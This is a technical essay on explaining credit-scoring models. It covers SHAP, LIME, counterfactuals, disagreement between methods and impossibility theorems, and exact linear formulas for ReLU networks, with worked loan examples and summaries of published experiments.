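SHAP takes the gap between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group, and divides that gap among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the method on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among the players who produced it together.

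The calculation begins with every feature unknown, so the best available guess is the reference group's average. It then fills in the applicant's real values one at a time and records how much each addition changes the expected score. Because the order matters when features interact, SHAP averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, where |S| is the number of features in S and p is the total number of features. The term v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features there are about a million sets, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

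Consider an applicant with d = 1 and m = 0, whose score is −1. Her SHAP values depend heavily on the reference:

| Reference | Its average score | Effect of debt if added first | Effect of debt if added second | SHAP value for debt | SHAP value for missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant at (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The four applicants with d and m of 0 or 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
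| The applicant at (0, 1) | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

All three rows are correct, and in each the two SHAP values add up to the gap between her score and the reference. But none of them can be used to predict what happens if she changes her debt. Paying it all off leaves her score at −1, even where debt has a SHAP value of 0.25 or 1. Raising d to 2 takes her score to 1, even though debt has a value of 0 in the first row. The value of −0.75 for missed payments means that having none helps her compared with the group, not that missing more would help her.

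LIME and SHAP are closely related mathematically. Lundberg and Lee showed that a LIME-style regression on the presence or absence of each feature gives exact Shapley values if a particular formula sets the weight of each altered copy. That weight depends on how many features are present, not on how close the copy is to the applicant, and is largest when nearly all or nearly none are present.

### Counterfactual explanations

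A counterfactual explanation, the third common form, gives a change that would reverse the decision. The lender refuses the applicant at (0.5, 1.5), who would qualify if d fell to 0.25 or m fell to 1.

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual with one query, which isn't true of a SHAP value. Choosing which change to report is harder. The debt route is shorter on the rescaled axes, but those axes reflect how someone chose to scale the data, not how hard it is to repay a loan. The other route may be impossible, since missed payments are in the past. A counterfactual also gives the applicant only one way across the boundary and explains little about why she was on the wrong side of it.

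### Rows that could not exist

Altering the features of a photograph usually produces an odd photograph, but altering a person's record in a table can describe someone who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The target model's scores for such records may be erratic, and the explanation depends on those scores.

SHAP can handle unknown values in two ways. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average score among people who share the applicant's known values, which keeps the rows realistic but is hard to compute. They therefore also allow an approximation that treats the features as independent and fills in the unknown values from anyone in the reference group, which can produce unrealistic rows.

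The choice matters when columns are correlated. Suppose the district code r equals m for all four applicants in the reference group. For the applicant at (1, 0), the independent version gives debt 0.25, missed payments −0.75 and district 0. The realistic version gives debt 0.17, and missed payments and district −0.33 each. It gives the district a share, even though the network never uses it, because knowing the district reveals the missed payments. The independent version avoids this mistake only by scoring people with r = 1 and m = 0, who don't exist in the data. An auditor who wants to know which inputs the network uses needs the independent version, but most SHAP charts don't show which version was used.

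Columns that hold categories cause further problems. Developers often convert each category into its own yes-or-no column. After this step, the German Credit data set used by Piaggesi and colleagues has 61 columns, 54 of which come from categories. If a sampler changes these columns separately, it can create a record of someone who both owns and rents her home. Even if it changes them together, there is no natural distance between renting and owning, so LIME's weights depend on an arbitrary choice of distance.

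The choice of reference group can also be a policy decision. Comparing a refused applicant with all applicants answers a different question from comparing her with approved applicants. If her debt is typical of all applicants but high compared with that of approved applicants, the value assigned to it could be near zero in the first comparison and large in the second.

### How often do methods disagree?

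Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said the methods disagreed if the top features, their order or their signs differed. All but one said the raw values from different methods weren't comparable.

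The team then measured disagreement on two tabular data sets: COMPAS, with 7 features for 4,937 defendants, and German Credit, with 20 features for 1,000 applicants. They trained four kinds of model and compared six explanation methods. For the neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on German Credit, which has more features, and at least as bad for the neural network as for logistic regression.

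One measure, the overlap between each method's top five features, makes agreement look better than it is on COMPAS, which has only seven features. Two random choices of five from seven would share 71 per cent of their features on average.

Some of the disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. In a linear model, the slope for a feature is its weight w, which is the same for everyone. The feature's SHAP value measures its contribution to one applicant's prediction. If features are independent, this is w × (the applicant's value − the average value), so an applicant with exactly average debt gets a SHAP value of 0 for debt, however large the weight. The difference between slopes and contributions probably explains a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found in all their comparisons. The two slope methods, plain gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients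 over noisy copies of the case), agreed with each other. So did the two contribution methods, gradients multiplied by the feature's value and integrated gradients (which add up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the case). Slope methods mostly disagreed with contribution methods.

One data scientist complained that two explanations gave bankruptcy opposite signs for the same loan refusal. If the applicant had never been bankrupt, both could be right. One sign would reflect that bankruptcy makes a refusal more likely, and the other that not having one counted in her favour compared with other people. If she had been bankrupt, a linear model could not produce both signs, so one explanation would be wrong.

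Few practitioners resolve disagreements between explanations by working out which case they are in. In an online study, the researchers showed data scientists and academics pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 86 per cent of responses about resolving disagreements, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. They chose a version of SHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements where it was an option, which may reflect its popularity more than its merits.

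### Unstable explanations

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so running it twice can give different explanations. Suppose it draws three copies of the applicant at (0.8, 0.4), changing only her debt. If it draws debts of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the fitted slope is 0, and debt appears irrelevant. If it draws 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5, the slope is 2. Drawing thousands of copies would remove most of this variation, but the explanation would still vary with the kernel width. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users shouldn't overlook such sources of uncertainty when they interpret LIME's explanations.

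Stability is hard to measure fairly. On 18 real data sets, Piaggesi and colleagues checked how similar the explanations were for neighbouring cases with the same predicted class. LIME scored 0.978, where 1 means identical, and SHAP scored 0.373. These scores don't settle whether LIME deserves its reputation for instability, because the test compared neighbours rather than repeated runs and used LIME's best settings. The test also favours explanations that report slopes over those that report contributions. A logistic regression has the same weights for everyone, but it scored 0.414 because the researchers multiplied its weights by each person's feature values. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is unreliable.

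Explanations can also change when the target model is retrained, because two equally good versions can rely on different features, as the loan mimics did with r and m. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If retraining can produce either a model that relies more on r or one that relies more on m, a faithful ranking has to change with the model. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models, and calling r and m tied leaves it incomplete. The argument requires only that such equally good models exist, and a proof assistant has checked it.

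This instability may reflect a change in the model rather than a fault in the explanation. If a bank retrains its model and the new one relies on a different feature, the explanation should change too. An applicant who gets two different reasons in two months may still find that hard to accept.

### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the right explanation for a prediction on real data, so researchers test explanation methods on artificial models whose workings they know. A linear model is the easiest case. With independent features, SHAP recovers exactly w × (value − average) for each feature, where w is the feature's weight, and LIME recovers the weights if it doesn't restrict the number of features. Both methods pass if researchers compare each with the quantity it is meant to estimate.

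Performance is much worse on harder models. Piaggesi and colleagues generated five synthetic classifiers for each number of features and explained 2,048 cases from each. They measured the cosine similarity between each explanation and the known answer, which is 1 when the two give features the same relative weights and 0 when they are unrelated:

| Features that matter + noise features | LIME | SHAP |
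|---|---|---|
| 4 + 0 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
| 8 + 0 | 0.267 | 0.350 |
| 16 + 0 | 0.102 | 0.030 |
| 16 + 16 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 16 + 48 | 0.054 | 0.030 |

With 16 features, which is fewer than many lenders use, both methods are close to useless by this measure. The researchers describe these classifiers as linear, but they can't be linear in the original features, because an ordinary logistic regression matched their decisions only 73 to 78 per cent of the time. The test also scores both methods against a single definition of the right answer, which could explain some of SHAP's poor result, though LIME's decline is just as steep.

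### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attribution methods can't be used to infer reliably what would happen if a feature changed. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the case's score and the reference group's average. (*The Attribution Impossibility* uses "complete" to mean a ranking without ties.) A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of curves, one per feature, each feature gets the value it would have if its curve were the whole model.

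Suppose an applicant wants to know whether more debt would raise or lower her score, and has only the attribution for debt. She needs a rule that turns this number into an answer. Let specificity be the chance that the rule is right when the score rises with debt, and sensitivity the chance that it is right when the score falls, in each case for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

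specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing without it. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both measures, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

The proof constructs pairs of models that behave differently near the applicant but have the same attribution. For example, suppose two models use only debt, d, and the reference group is two people with d = 0 and d = 2. Model A rises in a straight line from −1 at d = 0 to 0.2 at d = 1.2, then falls to −1 at d = 2. Model B is its mirror image, with the peak at d = 0.8. Both models give an applicant with d = 1 a score of 0 and the reference group an average score of −1, so debt gets a SHAP value of 1 in each. But a little more debt raises the applicant's score in model A and lowers it in model B.

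The theorem applies only if the set of possible models is rich enough to include shapes like these, which is true of ReLU networks but not of linear models. It is proved for continuous features, and the researchers say it extends to features with more than a few distinct values, which leaves out yes-or-no columns. It also doesn't apply to plain gradients, which can always be used to tell whether the score responds to a sufficiently small change.

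Networks trained on real loans may look nothing like these mirror images. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this objection with a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a bell curve. For a suitable reference group, the attribution has the opposite sign to the true slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

They also ran experiments on eight tabular and image data sets, training 10 networks on each. For 20 test cases per data set, they changed one numerical feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded how the output responded. They then tried to predict the response from the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at predicting which direction would raise the output or identifying which features mattered. LIME and gradient methods could do better on simple tables, but no method did much better than guessing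 on images.

The result on direction is good evidence that a common way of reading attributions is unsafe, but weaker evidence about how much information SHAP values contain. The researchers predicted that raising a feature would raise the output if its attribution was above some threshold, which they point out is how published applications read attributions. In a linear model, though, a feature with a positive weight has a positive SHAP value only for people who are above average on it. The same test would therefore do little better than guessing on many linear models, even though dividing each SHAP value by the person's distance from the average recovers the weight perfectly. This problem doesn't affect the theorem, which covers every possible rule, including one that divides.

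### Replies: state the question first

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it is meant to divide up a score, not to predict the effect of a change. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up a score has three properties they consider desirable: the values add up to the score, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features. These properties fully determine the values once a lender has chosen the reference group and how to treat unknown features.

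This is a good defence of using SHAP to account for a difference. A lender could say, "Compared with the average of our approved applicants, your debt added 0.3 to your score." That statement is precise and true, but it becomes misleading if the lender leaves out the comparison or the applicant concludes that paying off the debt would lower the score by 0.3.

For questions about change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then querying the model directly. For the applicant at (1, 0), scoring her with d at 0, 1 and 2 gives −1, −1 and 1. These scores show that paying off debt won't lower her score and that borrowing more could lead to a refusal, which none of her SHAP values showed. Direct querying takes much more computation when many features change together, and carelessly chosen values can again describe people who couldn't exist. But a lender asked about one or two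 features has little reason to use a more complicated method.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the target model so that explanation methods agree about it. The paper treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks and takes no position on whether they are accurate. Training for agreement would spare practitioners some confusion, but agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right, and the lender ends up with a different model.

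### Better local surrogates

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) changes two parts of LIME to try to make the local surrogate fit the target model better. Its method, HF-LIME, draws altered copies of the case from a ball around it, whereas LIME draws them from the whole range and gives distant ones less weight. HF-LIME also replaces the straight line with a set of hinges, which are terms such as max(0, d − 0.6) that are flat on one side of a point and sloped on the other.

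Hinges suit the loan network well. For the applicant at (0.8, 0.4), the effect of debt d is exactly −1 + 2 × max(0, d − 0.6), so a single hinge would replace the three conflicting slopes.

The researchers tested HF-LIME on five data sets, including one on credit, with three kinds of target model and six kernel widths. They measured the RMSE between the surrogate's and the target model's probabilities on 50,000 points around each case. On average, HF-LIME's error was 65 per cent lower than LIME's and 32 per cent lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method that samples the same way but fits a straight line. LEMON's error was already 47 per cent lower than LIME's, so much of the gain came from better sampling. HF-LIME wasn't always the most accurate. For a neural network on the breast-cancer data, at LIME's default kernel width, its error was 0.287, compared with 0.228 for LEMON.

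At its default width, LIME had an RMSE above 0.5 in 4 of the 15 combinations of data set and model, which is worse than guessing a probability of 0.5 everywhere. Its RMSE was 0.650 for the credit network and 0.985 for the breast-cancer network. The default width grows with the number of features, and Shrestha and colleagues say it is too wide to be considered local. The comparison favours the newer methods, because the test points come from the same kind of ball that those methods train on. Even so, HF-LIME's error on the credit network was 0.308, which is large for a probability.

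HF-LIME also loses some of the benefit of using hinges because it reports each hinge's coefficient as that hinge's contribution, whether or not the hinge is active for the applicant. Someone with d = 0.3 and m = 0.4 would see a coefficient of 2 for debt, although small changes in her debt have no effect. Plotting the hinges would avoid this. The researchers tested only how closely the surrogate fits, so we don't know whether people find hinges as easy to read as a line.

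Piaggesi and colleagues instead train one network to produce explanations for every case. Their method, ILLUME, learns a separate linear transformation of the features for each case, then fits a single logistic regression or decision tree to the transformed data. It converts the result back into weights on the original features. On the synthetic classifiers, the similarity of its explanations to the known answer was 0.588 with four features, well above LIME and SHAP, but fell to 0.181 with 16 and 0.077 with 64. Once trained, ILLUME explains a case in milliseconds, whereas LIME took 3 seconds with four features and 27 seconds with 32.

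If ILLUME's surrogate disagrees with the target model about a case, ILLUME uses the explanation of the most similar case on which they agree. The surrogate was wrong about 12 to 27 per cent of cases in the synthetic tests, so that share of people would have received someone else's explanation. A lender would have to disclose this, and an applicant could reasonably object.

### From many explanations to the whole model

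Developers often combine many local explanations to describe the model as a whole. The usual summary for SHAP ignores the signs and averages the size of each feature's values. These are the SHAP values for the four loan applicants, with the same four as the reference group:

| Applicant (d, m) | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| (0, 1) | −0.75 | 0.25 |
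| (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The average size is 0.5 for both features, so the summary correctly shows that they matter equally, but it doesn't show that they interact. The individual values do show this, because two applicants have the same debt (d = 1), but debt gets 0.25 for one and 0.75 for the other. In an additive model, those values would be equal. A plot of every applicant's SHAP value for debt against her debt can therefore reveal an interaction that doesn't show up in the average.

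A high average also doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove this with a model that depends on the square of one feature. If that feature is spread evenly around zero, it can have the highest SHAP importance but no overall direction, because high and low values have the same effect. A patient's body temperature might work like this in a model of medical risk.

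Their remedy is to pick the features with the highest average SHAP values, fit a linear model to the target model's outputs using only those features, and report the coefficients with confidence intervals. They also check the linear model's fidelity to the target model and how much the coefficients change when the rows are resampled. In effect, this is a linear mimic that uses SHAP to choose its features. It can't represent interactions either, but the fidelity check would at least show the resulting poor fit.

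Kim and colleagues tried this on random forests trained on seven real data sets. For a power plant's output, every selected feature had a clear direction, and fidelity (R²) was 0.98. For bike rentals, only 64 per cent did, and fidelity was 0.40. Ranking the features by SHAP importance would have looked equally reliable in both cases.

The California house price example shows why both checks are necessary. Fidelity was fairly high, at 0.78, but resampling the rows changed the set of coefficients by an average of 65 per cent of its overall size. Correlated features can cause this, since a mimic can use one in place of another. The resampling kept the same forest and the same selected features, so the 65 per cent figure probably understates how much retraining the model would change the coefficients.

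A reviewer can also read a few complete explanations instead of an average of thousands. For reviewers with time for only a few, Ribeiro and colleagues developed a way to choose a small set of cases whose explanations overlap as little as possible. In their example, the patient's ID number in a medical data set happened to predict the diagnosis. A model that had learned this would score well in testing, but the ID would appear in the explanations and a doctor would notice it at once. This works when the mistake affects many patients. If a model misuses a feature only for a small group, a reviewer who reads ten explanations may never see a case from that group.

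## Can an explanation of a neural network be exact?

An explanation of a neural network can be exact if the network uses ReLU or another piecewise linear activation function. Such a network applies a linear formula to each case, and anyone who has the weights can work out that formula without sampling altered rows or fitting a second model. But each formula holds only in one region of the inputs, and a network trained on real data can have nearly as many regions as training rows. An exact explanation of the whole network is therefore usually far too long to read, even though one for a single prediction is easy to compute.

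### Deriving the formula

For a given applicant, each ReLU unit is either on (it passes its sum along) or off (it outputs 0). Once we know which units are on, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds, so we can combine those steps into one linear formula.

For a network with one hidden layer, let x be the column of features, W₁ the weights into the hidden units (one row per unit), b₁ their biases, W₂ the weights into the output and b₂ its bias. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then

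score = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

The first bracket contains one coefficient per feature, and the second is a constant. Each further hidden layer adds a weight matrix and an on-off matrix, so with two hidden layers the coefficients are W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. Chu and colleagues derived such a formula for every activation function made of straight pieces. The version with on-off matrices comes from *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020).

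In the loan network, W₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), both hidden biases are −1, W₂ is (2, −1) and the output bias is −1. Both hidden units are on for the applicant with d = 0.5 and m = 1.5, so D changes nothing. The coefficient of debt is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2, the coefficient of missed payments is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, and the constant is −2 + 1 − 1 = −2. Her score is therefore 2d + m − 2 = 0.5, as before.

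The same coefficients come from tracing paths through the network. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) describes them as products of the active weights along the paths from input to output. Debt has a single path, through unit 1, which contributes 1 × 2 = 2. Missed payments have two paths, one through unit 1 that also contributes 2 and one through unit 2 that contributes 1 × (−1) = −1, for a total of 1. *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the coefficients are the gradient of the score, so in practice nobody has to multiply the weights by hand.

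The loan network has two units and so four conceivable on-off patterns:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Where the pattern occurs | Score | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | d + m at most 1 | −1 | 12.5% |
| On | Off | d + m above 1, m at most 1 | 2d + 2m − 3 | 37.5% |
| On | On | m above 1 | 2d + m − 2 | 50% |
| Off | On | Nowhere | None | 0% |

The last pattern can't occur, because it would need m above 1 and d + m at most 1, and debt can't be negative. The other three rows describe the network completely. Each region has straight sides because a unit switches on where a linear formula crosses zero.

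This answers some questions that mimics and circuits left open. No path leads from the district code r to the score, so r gets a coefficient of 0 even if r equals m in every record. The formulas also don't depend on how the network arranges its units, so the rewritten loan network, whose last unit is active when m is below 1 instead of above it, has the same three formulas.

A complete list can prove that missing more payments never lowers the score for any possible applicant, which a curve averaged over applicants can't do. This follows because the coefficient of missed payments is never negative (it is 0, 1 or 2) and the score doesn't jump between regions.

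### Two applicants, two exact explanations

The applicant at (0.8, 0.4) has a score of −0.6, and her formula is 2d + 2m − 3. The applicant at (0.5, 0.4) has a score of −1, and both coefficients in the formula are 0. The lender approves both applicants, and they have missed the same number of payments. Both explanations are exact, even though debt has a large effect in the first and none in the second.

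Moving the two applicants closer together, to (0.61, 0.4) and (0.59, 0.4), brings their scores to −0.98 and −1 but leaves the coefficients at 2 and 2 for the first and 0 and 0 for the second. The score changes gradually across the boundary, while the coefficients jump. Chu and colleagues' method therefore has, at every boundary, the inconsistency they criticised in local explanations, and its guarantee of consistency covers only cases in the same region.

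The coefficients alone would also be dangerous advice. The applicant at (0.5, 0.4) might conclude that debt doesn't matter, but if hers rose to 1.2, her score would be 0.2 and the lender would refuse her. Chu and colleagues therefore include the edges of the region in the explanation, and remove any inequality that the others make redundant. This applicant's explanation becomes "your score is −1 as long as d + m is no more than 1", which is short, true and useful. But a network with 160 hidden neurons could require up to 160 such inequalities, each involving every feature.

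Some researchers explain only part of the formula. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) selects a subset of the hidden units and reports the linear model that this subset computes, so one input can have several explanations. For the applicant at (0.5, 1.5), unit 1 alone gives missed payments a coefficient of 2, but the whole network gives 1, and only the whole network's coefficient predicts how her score changes.

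Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, conclude that a ReLU network doesn't need LIME or SHAP because its local formula is already exact. This is right for small changes to one application, where the line LIME fits can at best match that formula. But the conclusion doesn't extend to SHAP, which compares an applicant with a reference group whose members may lie in regions with different formulas.

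### The OpenBox experiments

OpenBox, the method of Chu and colleagues, passes each training row through the network, records which units are on, and stores the formula for each new pattern. It therefore lists only regions that contain at least one training row. If a new applicant falls outside these regions, OpenBox computes the applicant's formula and adds it to the list.

The researchers tried it on three small networks. One classified 20,000 synthetic points with two features. The other two classified photographs of clothing, telling ankle boots from bags and coats from pullovers. They then retrained each network with constraints that kept its weights non-negative and pushed most of them towards zero:

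| Task | Hidden neurons | Conceivable patterns | Regions found | Regions found with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 22 | 2²², or about 4.2 million | 266 | 41 |
| Boots or bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats or pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

Chu and colleagues found 266 regions out of 4.2 million possible activation patterns. They attribute the small number to strong correlations between neurons in successive layers, but with only two features, geometry rules out nearly all the patterns anyway. The first hidden layer has four neurons, and four lines divide a plane into at most 11 pieces. The 16 neurons of the next layer can divide each piece into at most 137, and the last two can divide each of those into at most 4. The network can therefore have at most 6,028 regions, and 266 contained data.

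The comparison of OpenBox with LIME used 600 test images per task, because LIME was too slow to explain the full test set in 24 hours. The predictions of LIME's local models differed somewhat from the network's on boots and bags, and dramatically on coats and pullovers. Some of the probabilities they predicted fell outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox's predictions matched the network's on every image, because its formulas are the network written in another form.

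To measure consistency, the researchers paired each image with its nearest neighbour and compared the two explanations. OpenBox gave identical explanations for about half of the pairs, and LIME's explanations were less similar throughout. The images in the other pairs presumably lay on opposite sides of a boundary.

The most informative test comparing OpenBox with LIME zeroed the pixels each method ranked as most important and measured how much the network's prediction changed. Zeroing OpenBox's pixels changed the prediction more on both tasks. The gap was wider for boots and bags, where the network was so confident about most images that its predictions barely changed on the altered copies LIME learns from.

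The constrained network for coats and pullovers was nearly linear. A single region held 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its linear formula classified 89.4 per cent of those correctly. That formula would classify at least 88 per cent of all 8,000 correctly. Logistic regression, which is also linear, classified only 84.7 per cent of the same images correctly, so it probably wasn't a very good linear baseline. Because the network was so close to linear, the clean explanations Chu and colleagues obtained for it are weak evidence about more nonlinear networks.

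With networks this tiny and no real data except images, the experiments don't show how many regions a credit model has.

### Home loans

Sudjianto, then at Wells Fargo, and his colleagues applied the idea to credit. Their data set contained a million home loans, modified for confidentiality, with 55 features and a default rate of about 1 per cent. They sampled it so that half the loans were defaults, which left about 6,600 loans for training. They then trained a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each.

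Of 1,024 possible patterns, 62 occurred. Fourteen of the corresponding regions contained either a single loan or only loans with the same outcome. The formula in such a region is still exactly what the network computes, but nobody can check whether it separates good borrowers from bad ones there. The largest region had 2,303 loans. When the researchers used its formula to rank every training loan, it reached an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.848 for the whole network.

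Most coefficients made sense to a lender. A higher FICO credit score lowered the predicted risk of default, and a larger loan relative to the value of the home raised it.

Sixty-two formulas with 55 coefficients each are still a lot to read, so the team merged regions that were close together and had similar coefficients. They moved small groups into the nearest large one, then fitted a new penalised logistic regression to the true outcomes in each group. Three groups remained:

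| Group | Training loans | Share that defaulted | AUC within the group | AUC on all training loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed borrowers | 5,602 | 46% | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Weak borrowers | 747 | 90% | 0.680 | 0.584 |
| Strong borrowers | 219 | 15% | 0.987 | 0.736 |

According to the paper's comparison table, merging slightly improved the AUC on test loans, from 0.8316 to 0.8388. Elsewhere the paper gives the original network's test AUC as 0.8429, which would mean merging slightly lowered it.

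Sudjianto and colleagues see three kinds of borrower, each with its own drivers of default. For weak borrowers, the most important feature was whether they were already behind on payments. For strong borrowers, it was whether the loan dated from before or after the financial crisis, but this finding is shaky. The strong group contains only about 32 defaults, too few to support a regression on 55 features, and its training AUC of 0.987 looks like overfitting. The three groups may not be necessary, because the regression for the third group, mixed borrowers, had a training AUC of 0.854 when applied to everyone, compared with 0.853 for all three regressions together.

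### What merging costs

The three regressions are fitted to the true outcomes, not to the network's formulas, and the network is used only to sort loans into groups. The result is a new model, which may be a better one, but its coefficients no longer explain why the original network refused a loan. This loss of exactness is easier to overlook than any loss of accuracy, since the AUCs measure accuracy, not fidelity to the original network. Sudjianto and colleagues also calculate p-values for the merged regressions and call the resulting interpretation exact, which can be true only of the new model.

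The home-lending network was small, but the team also trained a network of more ordinary size, with four hidden layers of 40 neurons, on credit data published by FICO. About 7,900 training rows fell into 7,423 regions, and 98.2 per cent of the regions contained only one row or only one outcome. A guarantee that everyone in the same region gets the same explanation is of little use when nearly everyone is alone in a region. Many of the formulas may still be similar, as the team found among the largest regions.

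They repeated the merging 100 times on each of four data sets. The region counts come from a single trained network, and the other figures are averages on test data:

| Data set | Regions | Groups after merging | Measure | Network | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wave with one feature | 64 | 10.3 | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.0486 | 0.0721 |
| Two circles, one inside the other | 530 | 9.4 | AUC (higher is better) | 0.917 | 0.872 |
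| Boston house prices | 155 | 4.0 | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.0074 | 0.0079 |
| FICO credit data | 7,423 | 1.6 | AUC (higher is better) | 0.800 | 0.805 |

Merging made predictions barely worse on house prices and slightly better on the FICO data, where one run ended with a single logistic regression for everybody. That fits Tan and colleagues' finding that many of the FICO curves are nearly straight. On the wave, where the true pattern bends repeatedly, the error rose by 48 per cent. So merging works best when the network does little that a linear model can't, which is also when the network is least needed.

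Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, similarly give up exactness, arguing that exact regions are too numerous and too specific to single cases for anyone to compare explanations across people. Their method trains a wide network with one hidden layer to mimic the deep one, sorts cases into a few groups with similar on-off patterns, and fits a linear model in each group. A separate logistic regression then describes which features put a case in its group. They report competitive accuracy on tabular and image data. But the mimicry, the grouping and the new linear models each introduce a mismatch between the explanation and the original network. Their analysis of a simplified case also suggests that using more groups can improve the approximation but make each case's group assignment less stable.

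Software can use a full list of regions even if no person reads it. In *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2025) convert networks into explicit lists of regions and formulas, which other programs can use to verify properties of systems such as aircraft collision alerts. A lender could use such a list to check that the coefficient for missed payments is not negative in any region. The check would have to include regions without training rows, which OpenBox does not examine. Preto and Finger also warn that the list may grow exponentially with the size of the network.

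### When only queries are possible

Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* that someone who can't see a model's weights can recover its local formula, as long as the model returns probabilities. Their method, OpenAPI, converts each probability to a logit, which is linear in the features within a region. With k features, the formula has k + 1 unknowns, the coefficients and the constant.

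Querying the case itself and k points near it gives k + 1 equations, which almost always have a solution, even when the points lie in different regions and the solution is wrong. OpenAPI therefore adds one more point. If all k + 2 equations have a common solution, the formula is exact with probability 1, because points from different regions would produce a common solution with probability 0. If they don't, OpenAPI halves the box from which it draws the points and tries again.

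Suppose an outsider can query the loan network's score. The score is −0.6 for the applicant at (0.8, 0.4), −0.2 at (0.9, 0.5) and −0.4 at (1, 0.3). Fitting a linear formula to these three scores gives 2d + 2m − 3. If the extra point is (0.4, 0.4), the formula gives −1.4 but the network returns −1, so the outsider has to continue the search in a smaller box. If the extra point is (0.7, 0.5), the formula and the network both give −0.6, and the outsider can stop.

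Cong and colleagues tested OpenAPI on 1,000 images from each of two data sets, using a network with 484 hidden neurons, and checked the results against OpenBox. OpenAPI needed between 10 and 11 rounds on average, which comes to more than 8,000 queries for each 784-pixel image. A loan model with 20 features would need only about 210 queries for ten rounds. By the tenth round the box is 1/512 of its original width, which suggests that a very small change to an input may be enough for a different formula to apply.

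A simpler method nudges each feature up and down by a small fixed amount and measures the slope. With a step of 0.0001, all of its points stayed in one region for at least 99 per cent of the images, and it needed far fewer queries than OpenAPI. Unlike this method, OpenAPI detects when the points fall in different regions.

Tabular data creates difficulties that these images didn't. The proof assumes that every feature can take any value in the box, but a vendor's system may not accept a value of 0.3 for homeownership. The method also fails if the vendor returns only a decision, or a score rounded to a whole number, because the equations will no longer match exactly. Even with full access to probabilities, Cong and colleagues ran into rounding errors when the model was almost certain, because neighbouring points then gave practically the same output.

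### Trees and attention

Tree ensembles also divide the inputs into regions, but each leaf of an ordinary tree returns a fixed number, so the total score is constant within each region. The exact local formula therefore has a coefficient of 0 for every feature, as it does for the loan applicant at (0.5, 0.4). Changing a feature can change the decision only if it moves the input across a boundary into another region, and an ensemble of hundreds of trees has very many boundaries.

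Sudjianto and Zhang describe an exception, boosted linear trees, which have a linear formula in each leaf. Adding up one formula from each tree gives another linear formula, so an exact explanation with useful coefficients is possible. OpenAPI also worked when Cong and colleagues tested it on single trees with a logistic regression in each leaf, taking 6 to 9 rounds.

The derivation fails for models with smooth activation functions and for those built on attention, including TabPFN. It relies on the on-off matrix staying the same throughout a region, as it does in a ReLU network. A transformer's attention weights change with every small change to the input, so the model is not linear in any region.

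*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial substitute. Multiplying a language model's ordinary gradients by its input doesn't reproduce its output. The paper therefore treats certain input-dependent parts of the model as constants before taking the gradients. Multiplying the resulting matrix by the input reproduces the output with an error of about a millionth of the output's spread, in two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

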